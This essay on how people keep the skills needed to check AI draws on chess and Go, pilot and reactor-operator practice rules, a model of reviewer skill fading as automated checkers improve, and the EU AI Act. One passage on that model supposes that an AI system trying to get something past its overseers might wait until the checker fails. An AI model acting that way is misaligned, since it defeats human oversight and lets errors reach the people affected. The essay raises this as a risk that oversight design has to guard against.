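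### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Within a few years, top players admitted that they couldn't beat the best programs running on an ordinary PC (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). Yet Chess.com, the most popular chess site, grew from one million members in 2010 to ten million in 2014 (Chess.com, *Chess Stats*), then to 35 million in June 2020 and more than 277 million now (Averre, 2026, *Chess is booming*).

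Chess has clearly survived unbeatable machines, but they don't seem to have caused its boom. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*, which came out 23 years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

Membership figures also overstate the boom, because people can lose interest without closing their accounts. Chess.com's *The Board Report* (2026) gives 252 million members at the end of March and an average of 9.7 million daily active users, about 4% of members. Most users seem to play without studying. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that most newer fans play a couple of games a day on their phones and hardly any buy chess books. The company's chess courses had 630,000 active users in the first quarter of 2026, about a fifteenth of the number who used the site on an average day. Chess.com also offers puzzles and computer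 coaches, so more people than that do some training. Still, a quick game on a phone is closer to what Ericsson called play than to deliberate practice.

Go offers better evidence that people can improve after machines surpass them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

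Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move it would have made. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. According to Bilalić and colleagues, a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues found a gain of about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving most.

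Players seem to have learned something about why good moves work, rather than simply memorising the machine's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, they found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and players could hardly have memorised the best replies there, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that appeared in no earlier recorded game.

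AI was probably responsible for the improvement. In a study described by Bilalić and colleagues, Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. But better programs don't always make people improve faster. In chess, Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players' moves got better fairly steadily over four decades, and that the latest generation of programs had made no significant difference by 2021.

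Go professionals play for a living, so their progress doesn't show what people will do in their spare time. *Opening strategies in the game of go* reports that amateurs have noticeably improved too, and calls superhuman AI a boon to the game. It may not be a boon everywhere, since income from membership fees at Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, fell by about 4% in the year to March 2025. Professionals now spend their days reproducing moves that AI suggests instead of developing their own style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and some people dislike this.

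### Why checking contracts is less fun

Chess and Go players get clear feedback, because a program can show them after a game which move lost it and what they should have played instead. A lawyer who misses a bad clause in a contract may not find out for years, if ever.

Chess players also have ratings that rise and fall with their results, and can find an opponent of similar strength at any hour. Timur Turlov, the new president of the International Chess Federation, wants an official online identity that would carry a player's rating from one site to another. Lawyers have no ratings for checking contracts, and few would do it for fun.

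Chess players also practise thinking unaided in every tournament game, because consulting a program is cheating. The lawyer's employer, by contrast, probably wants her to use AI because it is faster, so she has to set aside extra time to practise without it.

Employers or professional bodies could supply some of what is missing by turning practice on flawed contracts into ranked contests. Computer security already has something similar. Programmers compete to break into systems built for the purpose, and some companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software. Checking a long document such as a 60-page lease would be harder to make enjoyable than these security challenges.

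Competing with AI might also motivate people to train. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo made him realise he had to study Go more. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) looked for a similar reaction among 403 professional writers. It asked how much they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, and how their effort to develop 21 skills, such as persuading clients, had changed since AI arrived.

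Writers who saw AI as more of a rival reported putting more effort into their skills, but the relationship was weak. Writers who scored one standard deviation higher on rivalry reported 0.23 standard deviations more effort, and rivalry, collaboration, age, sex and education together explained only 6.5% of the variation in effort. Rivalry may not have caused the extra effort, because writers who take the most pride in their craft may both practise more and resent AI more.

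The survey didn't test anyone's skills or follow anyone over time, so it can't show the "long-term skill deterioration" that the abstract attributes to collaborating with AI. Collaboration had no clear relationship with overall effort. The writers who reported the most effort saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator.

Their comments suggest why others had cut back. Some had stopped working on partly developed skills because AI could fill the gaps. A copywriter whose client required AI said the work took less effort and they no longer put in the same energy. Rivalry was also more common in creative jobs, such as poet or author, than in technical and business writing, which is probably more like checking reports.

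### A rough estimate

We can estimate what share of adults might keep up a useful skill by multiplying three numbers: the share who do some mental training, the share of those who train a skill that helps with checking AI, and the share of that second group who keep it up for years.

The first share comes from the American exercise figures given earlier: 5% by motion sensor, 22.5% for people who say they meet both guidelines, and 47% for the aerobic guideline. The other two shares are guesses.

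| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do some mental training (from exercise) | 5% | 22.5% | 47% |
| Of those, train a relevant skill (assumed) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Of those, keep it up for years (assumed) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all adults | 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Number, out of about 270 million US adults | 270,000 | 4.9 million | 38 million |

All of these assumptions could be wrong. Mental training may never be as popular as exercise, which has well-known health benefits and visible results. The second row assumes that at least half of people would rather do puzzles, play chess or learn a language than practise finding errors. The third row may be too low, because exercise surveys count people who currently exercise, many of whom have already kept it up for years.

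The optimistic result is about 140 times the pessimistic one, so the table is not a forecast. But it shows that training could be popular and still leave most adults without a useful skill. Even if nearly half of adults trained, and half of them chose something relevant, only one in seven adults would learn a relevant skill and keep it up.

### Specialists and the public

Whether these numbers are high enough depends on what people need the skill for. Technical oversight means finding faults in particular systems and their output, such as a wrong dose or a security hole. It may need only thousands of practised specialists in each field. Democratic oversight means citizens judging claims about AI well enough to influence how governments and companies use it. If a company says its AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors, for example, many people should be able to ask whether the AI and the doctors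 saw equally difficult patients.

The 4.9 million people who keep up a relevant skill in the middle column may not be the people responsible for technical oversight. Suppose 10,000 Americans review AI readings of medical scans. If they train at the same rate as everyone else, 180 of them keep in practice in the middle column, and about 1,400 in the optimistic one. A retired accountant who is excellent at spotting false invoices can't replace the reviewers who fall out of practice.

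Specialists would probably train more than the general public, because their reputations depend on their skill and they already have much of the knowledge. Go professionals responded to AI by studying with it. But their opponents exposed any weakness straight away, whereas a radiologist's colleagues may not notice that she is slowly getting worse. Voluntary training could help technical oversight if specialists took it up, but a hospital would learn almost nothing from the general popularity of training about whether its own reviewers were keeping in practice.

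Democratic oversight requires skills that are less specialised, such as the general rules of reasoning that short lessons can teach. But many more people need them, because 1.8% of adults are too few to outvote the rest.

A small minority might still have influence by asking good questions. Suppose a town picks 12 residents at random to advise on whether an AI system should decide who gets public housing. If 1.8% of adults have kept up a relevant skill, there is about a 20% chance that the group includes at least one of them. If 14% have, the chance is about 84%. One person who asks how many families the system wrongly turned down could improve the whole discussion, provided the others listen. She would have less influence in a national election, because most voters would never meet her.

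Uptake would probably also be unequal. By 2023, Americans with a postgraduate education were almost three times as likely to read on a given day as those with a high school education or less, and Bone and colleagues found that the gap had widened over 20 years. People with disabilities were less likely to read than people without, and that gap widened too. Exercise is also more common among people with degrees.

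If mental training followed the same pattern, the people best able to challenge AI would often not be the ones its mistakes hurt most. For example, an AI system that wrongly refuses disability benefits harms people who are ill and often poor. Trained people who never claim those benefits may not notice the problem, or may care more about errors in the software that manages their pensions.

Some division of labour is harmless. Most people can't check a bridge design and can safely rely on engineers who can. But they still have to decide whom to believe when a company's experts say its AI is safe and independent experts disagree. Someone who can't follow the arguments may believe whoever sounds more confident, and AI can help either side sound confident.

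## Do required practice and better tool design do more than voluntary training?

For people whose job is to check AI, required practice would probably do more than voluntary training, because it also reaches those who wouldn't volunteer. Governments already require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to practice, although the rule for pilots covers only some of the skills they need. Tools that make people do more of the thinking are also promising, but most of the evidence for them comes from short experiments.

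### Rules that force practice

An American reactor operator who stops working shifts soon loses the right to run the plant. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires her to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts as an operator every quarter, which is about a tenth of a full-time job. If she falls short, she must do the job under supervision for 40 hours, including a complete tour of the plant, before she resumes.

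Ordinary shifts are poor practice for emergencies, so operators also go through a training programme that starts again at least every two years. In the standard version, they practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and rarer problems every two years, such as a faulty automatic control system. They can do much of this in a simulator. They must also pass a written exam and an annual operating test, and the results show where each operator needs retraining.

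Airline pilots have a simpler rule. Under *Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot can't fly a type of aeroplane for an airline unless she has made three takeoffs and landings in that type, or in an approved simulator, in the past 90 days. If she hasn't, she has to make three under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

This rule doesn't specify how much she must fly by hand or require her to navigate without the flight computer. Casner's pilots flew regularly and presumably complied, yet all but one made errors when they lost their automation. Three landings a quarter may keep a pilot good at landing, but they give her little practice at working out where she is.

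### Advice that nobody measured

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, both in training and on ordinary flights.

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had never checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it limited it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew.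 FAA officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this.

The tests had a similar weakness. Pilots had to show they could take off, land and handle abnormal events, but could use varying amounts of automation. One pilot who conducted these tests told the auditors that most people "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making a mistake while someone is grading them. Radiologists would probably do the same if a hospital let them use AI in an annual test, and their scores would be a poor measure of their unaided performance.

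People's own reports of how much they practise cannot replace measurements. In Gillen's study of 30 pilots, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group as a whole fell below the FAA's standard.

The auditors also worried about monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like overseeing AI. They cited a 1994 review that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans they examined specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out. One method experts suggested was to test whether pilots notice a change in the autopilot's settings, much as an employer might test workers by planting an error in an AI's report.

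A separate FAA rule gave airlines until 2019 to add hand-flown departures and arrivals to their simulator training. On ordinary flights, the FAA still only recommends hand-flying. It repeated this advice in 2017 (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*) and again in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not legally binding.

Europe is no stricter than the United States. According to the European regulator EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA recommends practice, but it is more cautious than the FAA about practising on flights with passengers and wants airlines to consider the weather, traffic and workload first.

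### Why better AI can leave worse reviewers

Employers might neglect practice because they don't pay for all the harm that errors cause. But in a model by Gan and Gan, even an employer that pays for all of it can have good reason to let its reviewers' skill fade.

The model covers an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers. They share three sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error: what someone without special training would notice, the reviewers' skill and the checker. The model adds these up to get the total evidence, *E*. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, their chance of detecting an error is:

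detection rate = Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Here √*E* is the distance between the bell curves for sound and faulty work, in standard deviations, and 1.645 is the cutoff that produces 5% false alarms. Φ turns the result into a probability, the share of a bell curve below that point.

A good checker reduces the value of human skill while it is working, because each extra piece of evidence adds less than the last. Suppose training raises reviewers' skill from 2 units to 3, and untrained common sense adds 0.25. With a weak checker that adds 2.25 units, the training raises detection from 68% to 76%. With a strong checker that adds 16, it raises detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%. If either checker fails, the same training raises detection from 44% to 56%.

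Gan and Gan then simulated organisations that choose how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the expected harm from missed errors. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The table shows the results when it fails after a long period of working well.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
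|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, reviewers get a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, they do only slightly better than people with no training for the task, who would detect about 13% of errors. They recover most of the difference within ten periods, but a period in the model has no set length and could be a week or a year.

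The organisation with the best checker does better over the long run, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But these averages hold only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. A software update might break the checker and introduce new errors at the same time. An attacker, or an AI system trying to get something past its overseers, might wait for the checker to fail. In those cases, the organisation would face the most errors when it was least able to catch them.

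An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% if it bears all of the harm.

A rule could require every organisation to be able to detect at least half of errors without its checker. In the simulation, this rule doesn't increase the total of upkeep and expected harm for organisations with either of the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill to meet it. For organisations with the best checker, it increases that total by about 15%.

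A quicker remedy is for reviewers with the best checker to accept a false alarm rate of 20% during an outage. They would then detect 50.6% of errors without extra skill, but would wrongly flag 196 of every 980 sound reports instead of 49.

### Training that starts too late

An organisation might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails, but they would have to make decisions in the meantime. In Gan and Gan's example of a reserve, mentioned earlier, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. If they need a skill level of 1 and start at exactly that, their skill over the first four periods is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so they fall short almost immediately. To have enough in the fourth period, they need:

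starting skill × 0.9³ = 1

starting skill = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, reviewers must start with the required skill level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. This starting level rises quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods, they would need to start with more than twice the required skill.

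They would need less if some trainees were about to qualify, or if working without the checker restored skill quickly. They might need none if the decisions could wait until the checker was working again, which is usually possible with a company's software update but not with a hospital's emergency scan.

Nobody has tested the model, and Gan and Gan chose its numbers for illustration. It assumes that reviewers and the checker provide independent evidence, so it leaves out automation bias and errors that both would miss. It also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, but they may go on trusting it if it fails silently. If reviewers are allowed to flag at most about 2% of sound work, a modest improvement to a checker that is still weak can make human skill more valuable rather than less.

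Even so, the basic argument is plausible. It assumes only that practice costs money and that people add little on a normal day, not that anyone is lazy or complacent. Appeals to employers' self-interest might therefore fail even when employers understand the risk.

To test the model, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing them without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get training to replace the practice they had lost. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases could show an employer whether its reviewers were far below the required level, but it would probably be too small to show whether they had got worse since the previous period.

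### Tools that leave some of the thinking to people

Separate practice takes time away from work, so it would be convenient if people could keep their skills while using AI. One way is for the tool to give hints instead of answers, as the tutor with guardrails did in the Turkish experiment. That helped students who were still learning, but a professional in a hurry may not put up with hints when she knows the tool could give her the answer.

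Tools can also make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs of this kind, including one that had people make their own decision first and one that made them wait for the AI's suggestion. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the AI's advice with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may do the least for the people who are least likely to train voluntarily.

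The experiment measured how much people relied on AI and did not test whether they kept their skills over months. But a reviewer who always commits to an answer before seeing the AI's gets some practice with every case, and also gets feedback if the AI is usually right. Recchia's experiment tested a related idea, making people read the AI's arguments for both answers first, and found no overall advantage.

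A tool might also steer people towards the practice that would help them most. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried this in a driving simulator. Their software estimates how much better a learner would do with help than without it in each situation, such as entering a bend at a certain speed. A small difference suggests that the situation is too easy or too hard to teach her much. The software guides her towards situations where the difference is large, while still helping her drive well.

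In the first experiment, 30 people drove two laps of a racetrack alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. During practice, a third used this software, a third had ordinary assistance that blended their steering with a computer's, and a third had no help. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new software as with ordinary assistance. Lap times improved even more among people who practised without help, but the smoothness of their driving improved less and they had more than twice as many collisions.

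In the second experiment, another 30 people practised parallel parking. The new software again led to fewer collisions during practice than practising alone, though ordinary assistance was safer still. The new software's clearest benefit for learning came when people later had to park from an unfamiliar angle, where those who had used it improved more than seven times as much as those who had used ordinary assistance.

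These results suggest that a tool can teach people while keeping them fairly safe. But each group had only ten people, the experiments took about an hour, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't test whether the gains lasted. They also studied people learning a physical skill, not experts trying to keep a mental one.

They suggest adapting the method to programming, where an AI could supply a word, a line or a whole function depending on what the user needs to practise. Similarly, a tool for reviewers might delay its warning about an error that the reviewer could probably find with some effort, then show the warning before the work goes out. That would give the reviewer practice without letting the error through.

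### Scheduled work without AI

Hospitals could also set aside times or tasks for work without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommended after the Polish colonoscopy study. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of tasks should depend on the doctor. A medical student on her first day in emergency medicine should work out what might be causing a patient's chest pain without AI, guided by an experienced doctor. A senior trainee who has seen hundreds of similar patients can use AI for the same task without much risk to her development.

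This is close to Schneier's distinction between work and gym, but Tsim and colleagues give a reason not to let learners sort tasks into the two entirely on their own. They cite research in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Students who don't know what they are bad at will struggle to choose the tasks they need to practise. Tsim and colleagues want teachers to help students learn to make that choice, whereas simpler proposals would ban AI for a whole year group during part of its training.

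Little evidence supports any of this yet. Tsim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that AI prevents medical trainees from acquiring skills. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that a few days without AI are enough, because its doctors still worked without it on some days. If they did lose skill, working unaided on those days didn't prevent it, and they may have needed feedback on what they missed.

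Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tsim and colleagues repeat another team's example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread and never learned to operate without it, because they didn't need to. The example may understate the need for open surgery, since surgeons sometimes have to switch to it partway through an operation. Still, it makes sense to ask whether a skill is worth keeping before scheduling practice. If a hospital would never let doctors work without the AI, they need the skill of working unaided only if it helps them judge the AI's output.

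### What practice costs

Required practice without AI may slow work only modestly. Suppose AI lets a reviewer check 30 reports a day instead of 10. If she works without it one day in ten, she checks 280 reports in ten days instead of 300, a loss of about 7%. The loss grows as AI gets faster, but it never exceeds 10%, because she still uses AI on the other nine days.

The risk to safety could be more serious. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Patients who came on a day without AI might reasonably object to being part of someone's training.

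A hospital could avoid much of this by having doctors practise on old scans with known results, which poses no risk to patients. For new scans, a doctor could read each one alone before looking at the AI's assessment. The patient benefits from both readings, though the hospital loses some of the time that AI would have saved.

One weakness of simulated practice is that people know what to expect. Auditors of the FAA cited a 2013 NASA study that tested pilots on emergencies presented both in the predictable way typical of airline training and less predictably. The study found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. Reviewers should therefore get some practice cases unannounced among their normal work, provided someone removes the planted errors before they can do harm.

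### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

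Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. A hospital might argue that a radiologist's qualifications and an introductory course are enough. A regulator who believed she had lost the skill she qualified with would need a test to prove it.

The Act also requires systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little to reduce it. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even among experts. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

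Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules to fill the gap in competence. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on the share of errors they need to catch rather than a fixed number of hours. A radiologist, for example, might read a set of old scans each month that included some cancers the AI had missed. If she missed too many herself, she would work alongside a colleague until she improved.

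Such a rule would reach nearly all the radiologists who review AI readings, including those who would never train in their free time, because their employers can require them to practise. It couldn't do the same for democratic oversight, because once people leave school, nobody can require them to keep practising how to judge a company's claims about its AI.
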